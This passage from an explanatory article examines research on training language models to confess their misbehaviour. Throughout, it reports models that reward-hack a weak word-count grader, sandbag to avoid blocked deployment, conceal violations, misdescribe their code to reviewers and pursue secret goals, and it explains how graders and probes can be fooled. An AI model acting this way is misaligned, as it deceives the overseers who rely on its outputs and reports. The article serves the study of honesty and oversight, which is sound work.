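OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it had nothing to confess, so the share of violations it concealed must be higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. It also gives this breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

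| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the rest.) The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations.

According to OpenAI, almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. This limits how much confessions can help with wrong answers. A model that invented a dose may admit it, but one that incorrectly recalls the dose as 55 mg with high confidence is unlikely to report an error.

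If a model seldom hides what it knows, it is also harder to tell why training improves its confessions, since training may mainly teach it to check its work more thoroughly. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When bad behaviour had occurred, the trained model was more likely to report it as a failed objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training changed little in cases without bad behaviour.

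Results got worse on one test, in which the model may deliberately answer badly because a good score would stop its deployment. In most of the cases graded as failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. Whether that counts as a confession depends on the grading criteria.

### Flaws that the grader can't see

A grader has to recognise a flaw before it can reward a model for admitting it. If the grader could recognise every flaw, the trainer could penalise the flaws directly and wouldn't need the model to admit them.

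Barak and colleagues reply that an admission is easier to check than an answer. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The hack earns more reward on average. Suppose the model uses the hack and must then report on it, and a denial would also fool the grader half the time. A confession earns more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to the hack in its own code.

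In one experiment, OpenAI asked a model for text with a set number of words in each sentence and used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count. The grader became less accurate at judging the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader judged them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

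A word count is easy to check once someone points to it, but the argument is weaker for subtle flaws. Suppose a grader would accept a denial 99% of the time, but would understand and accept a complicated admission only 95% of the time. The model would then get more reward on average by denying the flaw. It could also make its report look candid by listing a few trivial faults and leaving out the serious one.

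A false account can also mislead a human checker. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests of an Anthropic model on tasks that tempt it to cheat. peralice skimmed the attempts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked fine. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly, and materially, from those in the code.

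More reviews are more likely to catch a flaw. If one review has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent reviews will. Real reviews tend to miss the same flaws, so the true figure would be lower, and more reviews also produce more reports of flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had further reviews check each reported flaw, and accepted a low score only if enough of the reports were confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders completely.

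A grader may also be able to compare a confession with signals inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it in real time. But if the trainer used the probes to set penalties, training might weaken the signal, much as training reduced the mentions of hacking in Google's run.

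### Confessing too much

Rewarding a model for admitting errors but not for accurately reporting sound work encourages it to confess every time. DeepSeek and OpenAI both guard against this by scoring the accuracy of the report. In DeepSeek's table, falsely confessing to a fatal flaw in a perfect proof lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76.

In the hallucination tests, the trained OpenAI model still confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers that contained no hallucination, and about 22% of its confessions were false. OpenAI attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion. False confessions also usually do less damage than concealed errors.

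False confessions become a bigger problem when real errors are rare. OpenAI's tests were designed to provoke failures, and the model hallucinated in 42% of cases. If it hallucinated in only 50 of 1,000 ordinary answers and confessed at the same rates as in the tests, it would admit about 47 hallucinations and make about 196 false confessions, so about four in five confessions would be wrong. The rate of false confessions may well be lower on ordinary questions, but a developer would need to measure it there before relying on the model's confessions.

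False confessions can be much rarer when the question is clear. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples instead of using rewards. In half of them, the model answered a factual question wrongly and admitted it when asked, and in the other half it answered correctly and said so. They then gave the model tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline.

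The original model always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions in at most 1% of the cases where it had no such goal. But a secret goal written in the model's instructions is much easier to report accurately than a hallucination, which the model may not recognise. The training also taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers on purpose, a drawback the researchers accepted so that it would have errors of its own to admit.

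### An honest report about a dishonest answer

A confession does not help a user who receives "50 mg, according to the leaflet" if nobody requests or reads it. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the confessions became more honest, but the answers still contained false counts. Li and colleagues likewise found no significant change in how often their model completed its secret goal. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and presents confessions as a way to monitor models and diagnose problems, not to prevent bad behaviour.

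Confessions are an alternative to reading a model's reasoning as a way to monitor it. Barak and colleagues tested whether confessions helped another model detect what had influenced an answer, such as a hint or a bias. In many cases, a monitor given confessions did worse than one given the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer truthfully about everything on the form without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions still worked when the model had produced no written reasoning.

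Lowering the reward for any answer whose confession reveals a flaw would bring back the penalty on admissions and the incentive to conceal flaws. A developer can instead use confessions to find and repair the tasks and graders that reward cheating, or ask for a confession before an answer reaches the user and hold back answers with serious admitted flaws.

DeepSeek's approach comes closer to improving the answer itself. Its model reviews its proof and tries to fix the flaws it admits, repeating this until it gives the proof full marks or runs out of attempts. This helps only if the model can fix the flaws it finds. In the leaflet example, a second attempt would help only if the file opened.

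Separate rewards also don't guarantee that confession training leaves the answers unchanged, because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of added parameters to produce the honest report and keeps them switched off while the main model answers. Training these parameters therefore can't make the answers worse or more honest.
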